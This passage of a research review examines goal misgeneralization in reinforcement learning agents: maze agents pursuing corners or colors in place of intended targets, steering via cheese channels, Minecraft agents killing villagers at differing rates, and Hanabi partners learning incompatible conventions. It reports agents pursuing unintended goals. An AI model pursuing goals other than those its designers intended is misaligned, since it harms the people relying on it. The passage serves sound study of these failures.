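The critic thus seems to assign a high value to being at the wall. To test whether the actor also had the goal of being there, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent with that goal should stop at the wall, or turn around after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and continued right. In the plotted episode, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor moved away from that point.

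This mismatch is possible because the critic only guides training, and the actor chooses actions at test time without it. The two need not be consistent in situations that never occurred in training. Touching the coin at the wall always ended the training episode, so an actor that would stop at the wall and one that would keep going would have earned the same reward.

For the same reason, the result is weaker evidence about the actor's goal than 114 out of 114 might suggest. It rules out an agent that stops at the wall. But the test begins where successful training episodes ended, so it can't distinguish a goal of going right from a habit of pressing right that nothing in training would have corrected. The researchers favor "move right" as a description of the actor's behavior, which fits both explanations.

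Langosco and colleagues also conclude from the mismatch that even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation, the actor might still pursue a different goal after a distribution shift. Inspecting a critic is therefore not enough to establish what an agent will do.

### Channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked more closely inside the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top right 5-by-5 region. Its network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process the image as a stack of grids.

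They first measured the agent's behavior in about 5,200 mazes with the cheese outside this region. In all of them, the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated, so the agent had to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. Its preference for cheese over the corner therefore depends on the maze. The networks trained with a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 region did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 region.

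A statistical model predicted much of this variation from three distances. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner or far from the square where the routes separate. The second of these was measured both in steps and in a straight line. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. The distance between the cheese and the corner contributed the most, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9 percent.

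Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an agent whose only goal is to reach the cheese in as few steps as possible. Mini and colleagues take its influence as a sign that nearby cheese activates cheese-seeking, even if a wall makes the route long. But straight-line distance is closely correlated with the number of steps, and dropping it lowered accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent. The researchers are more cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps.

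They then looked for where the network encodes the position of the cheese. About halfway through, the network represents the image as 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers inspected these visually and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese.

To test whether these channels affect what the agent does, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the decisive square in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The agent therefore uses information about the cheese's location from these channels, but the channels also respond to other things, since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese's location didn't. The effect was much smaller when averaged over every square in the first 30 mazes,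 where the action probabilities changed by 1.26 percent with cheese in a random location and by 0.88 percent with cheese in the same location.

The researchers could also steer the agent without retraining it. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage, at a chosen position in one cheese channel, often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success by the probability of taking the direct route to a target, adjusted for the number of steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete a ten-step route without deviating only about 2.6 percent of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of these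 edits, so the network must also process the cheese's location in other ways.

Another intervention used the difference between the network's values with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as part of the agent's goal, but their follow-up tests also fit a simpler interpretation, that the subtraction hides the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined, the subtraction had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. A difference computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. Channels that record where the cheese is would produce these results whether or not they also store the agent's attraction to it.

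*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined a later stage, where the network converts its visual input into directions. When one channel there had high values, the mouse almost always went up. When the cheese was in its training region, going up nearly always led to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the channel often had high values where going up led to the corner instead, and the mouse still went up in about 95 percent of cases.

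Setting this channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate at finding the cheese from 40 to 52 percent across 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The edit helped in 15.7 percent of the mazes and did harm in 3.5 percent. One guess from the project is that the mouse may have first learned to go to the corner, then to look for cheese, and that training may have ended before the earlier tendency disappeared. Testing this would require examining the network at earlier points in training.

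### Internal findings on other networks

Mini and colleagues repeated their behavioral analysis on the networks for region sizes 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. In all 13 networks, including the original one, the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner or many steps away. The effect of straight-line distance was less stable. A greater distance made the agent less likely to reach the cheese in nine networks, had no effect in three, and had the opposite effect in one.

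This is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on a single run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because each network was also trained with a different cheese region. The strength of each effect is also hard to compare between networks. Even for the original network, the coefficient for straight-line distance was −0.52 in the main analysis and −0.75 in the smaller one, so part of the variation comes from the choice of mazes and the sample size.

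They did not repeat the search for cheese channels or the steering experiments on the other networks. Another seed might produce an agent with similar behavior but a different internal organization. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, shows that such differences are possible in a related game. The agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, followed by a gem. The first layer of its network detected some of these objects with separate channels, but later layers used the same channels for all of them, with activity levels that depended on the target. The agent normally took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding the same constant to every value in a layer could make it take the green key first 94 percent of the time.

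The thesis attributes the contrast with the cheese channels to the larger number of goals. But its network also had 5 convolutional layers instead of 15 and came from a different training run, so the number of goals may not be the cause. The project trained five copies per layer of a tool for finding interpretable features. This checks the tool's reliability, but not whether another agent would develop the same structure. The summary lists replication in other environments and architectures as the most important next step.

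| Analysis | Agents examined internally | Check on another training run |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, critic and permeable wall | Apparently one | None reported |
| Mini and colleagues, cheese channels and steering | One | Behavior only, on 12 other networks |
| *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* | The same one | None |
| *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* | Mainly one | None reported; main pattern also found at other points in the same run |

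*MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) allows this kind of check on a much larger scale, using agents that play Minecraft. OpenAI's Minecraft agent VPT had been observed killing villagers who stood under leaves, apparently because it mistook them for tree trunks. The project produced 140 agents by fine-tuning VPT to follow instructions, with the same settings each time and controlled differences in randomness. Several attention heads, the parts of the network that select relevant information from what the agent has seen, kept their known roles after fine-tuning. But the agents differed substantially in how strongly these heads attended to the same important image.

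The agents' behavior also varied. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5 percent of the time and another nearly 50 percent, although they were similarly capable at ordinary tasks. Some runs differed at the start only in the last binary digit of a single weight, yet their agents varied in behavior nearly as much as agents trained with entirely different randomness. All 140 agents began as copies of the same VPT network, so the attention heads may have inherited their stable roles from it. Agents trained from scratch with different seeds might not share those roles.

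## Maze agents retrained across many seeds or many training histories

The Minecraft agents all started from one pretrained network. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) instead trained more than 1,000 maze agents from scratch to see how much their goals differed, and tested them in over 10 million episodes. Within each batch, the agents differed only in their random seed. The study built on an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line.

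### A maze small enough to repeat

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first reran the original code, and agents from several seeds again went to the gem. But they noticed that the line or the gem was sometimes missing from the images the agent received. Procgen draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64, so each square of a 25-by-25 maze ends up two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely in about half and the gem in about 20 percent.

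This favors the gem even if the agent has no preference. If an agent goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it can see both or neither, it will reach the gem first in 50 + (80 − 50)/2 = 65 percent of levels. Langosco and colleagues measured 89 percent, so visibility probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it makes the preference look stronger than it is. The line and the gem also had slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

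Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares, which kept the objects visible. They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colors, with red, green and blue each fully on or fully off. They also removed dead ends, so one object could never block the only route to the other. In the tests, touching either object ended the episode. Training an agent took about 40 GPU minutes instead of 40 GPU hours.

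The researchers tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels, none of which it had seen in training. They measured capability by mean episode length. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, and an agent that moved at random needed about 96. The mean can mislead, because an agent that solves most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the others may average 200 steps. The researchers rarely saw such agents.

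The researchers had to allow for accidental contact when measuring preference, as Langosco and colleagues had done with the invisible coin. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so they treat 80 percent as a full preference. With 1,000 levels, the standard error of a measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance in the test episodes can't explain why one agent scores 50 percent and another 80.

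### One batch of agents, three tests

Each of the 100 agents in the first batch was trained for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. In the original test, with a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem, though several were just as capable but had no preference. From these results alone, one would conclude that the agents follow color and that the seed makes little difference.

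The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same 100 agents again. Most were still capable, but many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. For example, the agent from seed 3016 went to the green line and the agent from seed 3472 went to the yellow gem, and both were fully capable. With a blue line, the agents favored the gem, and some lost much of their capability.

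The researchers didn't retrain the agents between tests, so the differences they saw with the green line already existed when nearly all the agents chose the gem over the red line. Langosco and colleagues were right that the behavior in their test was consistent across seeds. But agents that behave alike in training and in one test after a distribution shift can still behave differently in another such test.

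### Three color channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agent receives color. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has red and green fully on and blue off. A network can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward is the same. The table shows which channels show each object on a black background.

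| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. One that relies on the green channel can see both objects and may go to the line. The choice of channel is arbitrary, and a different seed can change it.

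This doesn't explain why the green line divided the first batch and the red line didn't. The researchers suspected the background textures, whose colors are spread unevenly over the three channels and can hide an object more in one channel than in another. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and tested each in 14 settings. The results for the red and green lines looked much more alike, which supports their suspicion.

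In test levels with a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly between the two. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Agents that preferred the red line lost some capability, while those that preferred the green line did not. The researchers suggest that the colors of the walls or the mouse may explain this difference.

If the channel explanation is correct, an agent that relies on the green channel should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line, which is invisible in that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to these two preferences across the 100 agents and found that one accounts for 56 percent of the variance in the other (R² = 0.56). They call the relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they expected.

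Shape could explain part of the rest. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel can't use brightness to choose between them. If it prefers the line, the obvious remaining difference is that the line has the shape of the training target. The channel would then determine which objects the agent can detect, and shape would influence its choice among them. Agents that rely on the red channel can detect both the red line and the gem, so their preferences in that test would depend on how strongly they respond to shape, which may vary from run to run.

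At least one agent seems to have learned something about both color and shape, with shape mattering more. Agent-8894 (the researchers name agents after their seeds) preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

### Rare behavior among 512 agents

The researchers had noticed some unusual agents in these batches, so they trained 512 more to look for others. The target was a white line on a black background, which is visible in all three channels and can be learned in more ways. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects and recorded its preference and capability for each pair, which gave 22 numbers per agent. They searched the data by sorting it and by using software that detects clusters and outliers.

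Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An agent that relied on the blue channel alone would behave this way, because yellow contains no blue. But Agent-410 and Agent-1278 very strongly preferred blue lines and might be expected to make the same choice, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but was strongly attracted to purple lines. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.

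A search through 22 measurements of 512 agents will always turn up some agents that look extreme. Agent-439's preference is still a real property of that agent, since it was measured on 1,000 test levels. How often such agents occur is much less certain, because only one was found. A study with a handful of seeds would probably have found none.

### The agents trained on a red line

In another batch, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line was visible only in the red channel, so the agents had no other channel to rely on, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. But when they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half pursued the gem. The researchers could not explain this and left it for future work.

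In other tests of the same batch, agents faced a red line and a blue or green line, and some reached the red line first in more than 80 percent of episodes. An agent that merely ignored the other line would be expected to do so in 80 percent, so these agents seem to have avoided it. The researchers suggest that they may have treated blue and green lines as walls. By contrast, Agent-1983 capably pursued a blue line when the other line was green, though it had trained only on red.

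A possible explanation is that training never taught these networks how to respond to a target containing green or blue. Their response could then depend largely on their random initial weights, so that added green attracts some agents and repels others. A yellow line is a red line with green added, so agents repelled by green would go to the red gem, and the others would go to the line, which has the right shape. Agents trained from different seeds would therefore choose differently, though not necessarily in an even split. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents.

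The difference between red and green lines disappeared for agents trained on yellow when the backgrounds were gray, where lines of every color are visible in all three channels. Agents trained on gray backgrounds also lost capability much more often in the tests, so many of their choices are harder to interpret as evidence of goals.

### What the seed changed in these runs

One seed controlled both the initial weights and the training levels, so two agents might use different channels either because their networks started differently or because they saw different mazes early in training. Training agents with every combination of ten weight seeds and ten level seeds would help separate the two effects. This would take 100 runs, the same number as in most of the batches, and about 67 GPU hours.

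It is also debatable whether these agents differ in their goals or only in what they can see. If an agent that relies entirely on the red channel meets a green line and a yellow gem on a black background, it sees only the gem and goes to it. Under the behavioral definition, the agent is pursuing the gem, and a designer who wanted the line would be just as disappointed. But the agent has not chosen between two objects it recognizes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn any meaningful generalization, and that the channel effect may be limited to toy problems because real-world photographs rarely contain pure colors.

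The textured mazes with the green line are the best evidence that seeds can change goals, because most agents remained capable in that test and the textures make it less likely that the line was completely invisible to them. Some of the disagreement between agents could still come from the line being hard to see.

### Many training histories, one seed each

Brown and Young varied what their agents trained on, rather than the random seed. Each agent learned to reach one object in 8-by-8 mazes during 3 million steps of PPO, and many then trained for another 3 million steps on a second object. Brown and Young call each sequence of training stages a pipeline. The training objects were crosses, plusses, diamonds and rings in black, red or blue.

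The researchers first trained twelve agents on one object each. They then copied each agent eight times and trained the copies on the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained in mazes with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298 agents.

The tests added a new color, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

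Nothing in training required the agents to behave consistently in these tests. An agent could have chosen a red cross over a blue ring, a blue ring over a black plus, and a black plus over a red cross. Brown and Young tested for consistency with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Each object gets a score V, and the predicted probability that the agent reaches A before B is

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

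If A scores 200 points more than B, and B scores 200 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 76 percent of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 91 percent of the time. So the 24 objects' scores have to account for all 276 comparisons. For each agent, the researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would favor in each remaining pair. They repeated this until they had predicted every pair.

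The predictions were correct for 89.73 percent of the pairs, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. This excludes pairs whose two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The agents therefore had a fairly stable order of preference among objects that they had mostly never seen in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found no clear cycles of preference. Only Agent-6406 appeared to have one. It preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the margins were so small that they attribute the cycle to chance.

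A consistent order in an agent's choices is weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. If a network has learned a detector for its target and moves toward whatever activates the detector most, its choices will fit a set of scores almost perfectly, even if it has learned only how much things look like the target.

The comparison also leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. An agent that reached A in three episodes, B in one and neither in 96 would be scored as having a 75 percent preference for A. This matters because Brown and Young report that their agents typically don't pursue most objects. They track these failures by including "no object" as a competitor with its own score, but the 89.73 percent alone doesn't distinguish a capable agent with a clear preference from one that rarely reaches either object.

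### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model, using a method they call latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its pipeline alone. The model represents the agent by ten numbers, as many as there are colors and shapes, and calculates how training would change them. It doesn't simulate the network's 4.8 million weights.

In the model, an object's value v is the sum of the values of its color and its shape. When two objects a and b are present, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

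e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on an object without a distractor raises its value until it reaches a fixed level, about 1.43 in the fitted model. How the increase divides between color and shape depends on the strength of each feature, which the researchers estimated from the behavior of all 298 agents. The model also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another.

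The fitted strength is 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. If all values start at zero and the small interactions between features are included, training on a red cross gives the cross shape a value of about 0.97 and red about 0.47. Training on a red diamond gives red 0.80 and the diamond shape 0.63. This matches the agents' behavior. The agent trained on a red cross favored crosses over red objects, and the agent trained on a red diamond favored red objects.

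The same calculation shows how an early goal can persist. Suppose the agent that trained on a red diamond now trains on a red cross. Red already has a value of 0.80, and training on the diamond has lowered the value of the cross shape to about −0.20, so the red cross starts at 0.60. Training needs to add only another 0.83, and part of that goes to red. The agent ends with values of about 1.07 for red and 0.36 for the cross shape, whereas an agent trained only on the red cross values the cross shape at 0.97. The diamond shape keeps its value of about 0.60 because nothing in the second stage gives the agent a reason to lower it.

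Brown and Young found this pattern in the real agents. The agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued the cross shape much less than the agent that trained only on the red cross. An early goal could persist even when the two targets had nothing in common. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. To check that this was not just a general preference for such objects, the researchers compared agents whose training pipelines differed only in one feature of the first target. Agents that had trained on the feature valued it much more.

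The table compares the full model with simpler versions. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, and zero would be a perfect prediction.

| Prediction method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Pipeline model, last stage only | 0.204 |
| Pipeline model, stages treated as simultaneous | 0.153 |
| Full pipeline model | 0.151 |
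| Scores fitted to each agent's own behavior | 0.092 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, so early training has a lasting effect. Ignoring the order of the stages makes almost no difference overall, although order does matter when the two targets share a feature, as in the red diamond and red cross example. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a relatively small part of the variation.

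The pipeline model can't predict behavior peculiar to one run, but scores fitted to an agent's own behavior can capture it. The gap between the last two rows (0.151 and 0.092) therefore includes the effects of the seed as well as errors in the model. The full model covers nearly 80 percent of the distance from equal probabilities to the fitted scores, so the training history explains most of what such scores can explain. At least in these mazes, chance doesn't seem to be the main influence on what an agent pursues.

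This conclusion needs some caution because the agents were not independent. If one of the 12 starting agents had an unusual preference, its eight copies could inherit it, and the preference might appear in the model as an effect of the target's color or shape. Testing the model on pipelines left out of the fit doesn't fully solve this, because the fit may still include another copy of the same starting agent.

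### Symmetries in place of repeated seeds

Brown and Young acknowledge that they trained only one agent per pipeline, but argue that symmetries among the many permutations of colors and shapes serve a similar role to repeated seeds. For instance, agents trained on red, blue and black crosses provide three separate tests of how strongly a cross shape affects behavior. If one run is unusual, the other two will partly compensate.

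The fitted strengths give this argument some support. Red and blue each use one color channel, so they should affect an agent about equally, and their strengths are close, at 4.5 and 4.8. Such close agreement would be less likely if random differences between runs had a large effect on these estimates.

The argument is stronger for averages than for individual agents. The preferences of the 12 single-stage agents without distractors are based on three runs for each shape and four for each color. More importantly, if a red-cross agent and a blue-cross agent behave differently, the cause may be the color or the seed. Separating the two requires training several agents with the same pipeline. The experiment therefore can't show how often a second run of the same pipeline would produce a different preference.

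Ritter, Barrett and colleagues did measure this directly in image classifiers (*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). They trained 15 networks that differed only in the seed to recognize objects in photographs. They then showed each network an object along with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same color, and recorded which one it treated as more similar to the first. All 15 networks reached nearly identical accuracy. The networks chose the shape match in 62.8 percent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, and this rate did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

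All the networks developed a shape bias, so the seed changed the strength of the preference more than its direction. The test used only 50 sets of images, so one standard deviation corresponds to a difference of two or three answers. Each network's preference also fluctuated strongly during training. A maze agent tested at a single point might likewise have shown a somewhat different preference a little earlier or later.

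### Color or shape

Shape usually mattered more than color in Brown and Young's mazes, unlike in the original maze and the simplified version with a red line. Brown and Young consider their result consistent with earlier evidence that convolutional networks tend to favor shape.

However, that evidence comes largely from networks whose training rewarded attention to shape. Ritter and colleagues used photographs labeled by type of object, and objects of one type usually share a shape more reliably than a color. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained small networks on artificial objects whose names depended only on shape, and the networks learned to generalize by shape. When names depended on color instead, the networks learned to generalize by color and needed less data to do so. Before training, their convolutional network matched objects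 by color 42 percent of the time, by shape 38 percent and by texture 20 percent.

For Brown and Young's single-stage agents, by contrast, the target's color and shape predicted the reward equally well. In earlier experiments with this kind of ambiguity, networks mostly favored color. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when color and shape both perfectly predicted an image's label, color was easier to recover from the trained network's internal activity, as it had been before training. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) found that three types of network all strongly favored color when trained on images of simple shapes in which several cues all indicated the same label.

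*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning agents trained in a simulated room to find the object that a word referred to. Some words named colors, some named shapes, and a made-up word always went with one object, such as a black pencil. The agents were then given the made-up word and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had learned eight color words and eight shape words tended to choose the object with the matching color. Agents developed a notable shape bias only when trained on 20 shape words and no color words. The researchers suggest that color is easier to learn because it is directly present in the pixel values, while the network has to compute shape from many pixels.

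A general bias of convolutional networks toward shape is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between the maze studies, which all used such networks. Several differences in set-up could matter more:

- **Image detail:** Brown and Young drew each maze square with 16 by 16 pixels, enough to make shapes recognizable. In the largest original mazes a square was only two or three pixels wide, so shape was hardly visible. This can't explain the contrast with the simplified maze, where a square was about 13 pixels wide.
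- **Choice of objects:** The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses and 6.1 for both plusses and rings, compared with 4.8 for blue and 4.5 for red. Diamonds had only 3.5 and black 1.6, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. A study that used only red diamonds would have found that color matters more. The line and the gem are likewise just one pair of shapes.
- **Network:** The original and simplified mazes used a network with 15 convolutional layers, and Brown and Young used one with three. Neither study trained both networks on the same mazes.
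- **Measurement:** Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested direct conflicts between particular objects. Brown and Young averaged each feature's score over many objects, including some that the agents rarely reached.

The background may also be important, given how much it mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work. On a black background, red and blue objects share no color channel. Brown and Young used black for the walls, so their floor must have been another color. If it was white, red and blue objects would both appear as dark patches in the green channel, distinguishable only by shape. An agent that relied on this channel would seem to follow shape and ignore color.

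This can't be the whole explanation. In the fitted model, training on red slightly lowers the value of blue, so the agents must have distinguished the two colors to some extent. Training agents on the same objects with light and dark floors, using several seeds for each, would show how much of the preference for shape comes from the way the maze is drawn.

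## Cross-play between separately trained partners

Playing with a new partner is another kind of distribution shift. Agents that learn a cooperative game together adapt to each other's habits. Pairing agents from separate runs changes the partner's habits but not the rules or the reward, and can reveal differences between runs that don't appear in their training scores.

Most of this research uses Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one per color, in order of rank, and scores one point per card, up to 25. Three misplayed cards end the game. A player can give a hint that points out all the cards of one color or rank in another player's hand. Hints can also carry a second, agreed meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that tells the partner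 to play its leftmost card. "Red" would work just as well, so agents from separate training runs may learn different codes.

### Two successful teams that fail together

In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with, while in cross-play the partners come from separate training runs. With ten runs of a two-player game, researchers can fill a 10-by-10 table with the average score of every pairing. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other 90 cells hold the cross-play scores. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that a large gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from training.

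*Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (Forkel and Foerster, 2025) illustrates the problem with a one-move game. Two players choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

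Suppose one run produces a pair that always picks A, and another run produces a pair that always picks B. Both pairs earn 2, the best possible score. If the two runs exchange partners, each new pair earns −2. Always picking C would have earned 1 with anyone, but self-play training favors A or B because they earn a higher score.

Whether the agents settle on A or B depends on chance. If the partner picks A with probability p, B with probability q and C otherwise, then picking A gives an average reward of 2p − 2q + (1 − p − q) = 1 + p − 3q, and picking C gives 1. A therefore gives a higher average reward than C once the partner picks A more than three times as often as B. The initial weights or a few sampled actions can create such an imbalance, and training then enlarges it.

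Separately trained partners can learn incompatible conventions even without neural networks. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 self-play runs of a tabular method on a tiny version of Hanabi. The runs started from different random values, and some ended with incompatible meanings for the same two signals.

### Training with relabeled partners

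Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Their method, Other-Play, requires a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabeling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the game above, swapping A and B is a symmetry. Other-Play trains the agent with a partner whose labels it changes at random, so it maximizes

average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

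where J is the expected return, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a randomly chosen relabeling. A player that always picks A now meets a partner that picks A half the time and B half the time, for an average of (2 − 2)/2 = 0. Picking C still earns 1, so the agent learns to pick C.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colors. In each training episode, each player sees the colors under its own random rearrangement. The partner can still learn from a hint about blue cards which cards share a color, but a convention such as "blue means play your leftmost card" no longer works, because the partner may see that hint as green.

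Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tested a version of SAD with an auxiliary task, predicting whether each card in the agent's hand is playable. For each method, they trained 12 agents and paired them in every combination.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
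|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. In one mismatched SAD pair, an agent hinted a color to mean "discard your first card," but its partner understood it as "play your second card."

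Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on the symmetries in its list. One agent trained with it used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". This convention survives rearranging the colors because it treats them all alike. One such agent can also distort the average. The second row of the table implies that the worst of the 12 agents averaged only about 0.5 points with the other 11.

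These scores don't isolate the effect of the seed, because the 12 agents came from four network designs with three seeds each. Agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly under Other-Play, and cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated. In a small test with 20 people from a board game club, the best Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points with a human partner, compared with 9.15 for an ordinary self-play agent.

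*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced a method whose first stage produces agents that use no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, whereas Other-Play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Giving up conventions made separately trained agents compatible but lowered their self-play score by more than three points. Later stages of the method recovered much of that loss.

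### A larger entropy coefficient

Forkel and Foerster found that an ordinary algorithm could do as well as these specialized methods. They used independent PPO, in which each player learns from its own observations, and changed the entropy coefficient. PPO usually encourages exploration by adding a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The entropy coefficient sets the size of the bonus and is typically 0.01.

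The researchers trained four seeds of two-player agents at each of ten coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10. Cross-play was best at 0.05, so they trained four new seeds at that value to avoid reporting a setting that had done best only by chance. The table gives results for networks with the same kind of memory. A later version of the paper added results for 0.01 with three to five players.

| Players | Seeds | Self-play at 0.01 | Cross-play at 0.01 | Self-play at higher coefficient | Cross-play at higher coefficient |
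|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 4 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher coefficient is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. In cross-play, every player on a team comes from a different run, which may explain why the scores at 0.01 drop so sharply as teams grow. The partners differ only in their seeds, so the seed alone can reduce a team's score from near perfect to almost zero. Changing one training setting can largely prevent this.

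Independent PPO's lead over specialized methods is small. It reached a two-player cross-play score of 24.45, compared with the previous best of 24.30 from a successor to off-belief learning. With three players, the published record was 23.02, but Forkel and Foerster reached 24.47 when they reimplemented off-belief learning. That is higher than the 24.28 in the table and slightly below the 24.55 they got from PPO with a different network design.

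They explain that the entropy bonus changes the objective that training maximizes. Entropy has a single peak, at the policy that chooses every action equally often. With a small bonus, the one-move game has one peak where both players pick A and another where both pick B, and the seed determines which one a run climbs. With a large enough bonus, only one peak remains. At that peak, A and B must be equally probable, because otherwise swapping their labels would produce a second peak. When p equals q, picking A earns 1 − 2p and picking C earns 1, so C becomes the most probable action. At test time the agents always take their most probable action, so the randomness needed in training does not lower their test scores.

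The later version of the paper proves that such a threshold exists for policies stored as a table, if training follows the exact gradient. An earlier proof also covered noisy gradient estimates, but the authors withdrew that part after finding a mistake. The theorem therefore covers differences in the starting weights, but not in the sampled actions and minibatches, which a seed also controls.

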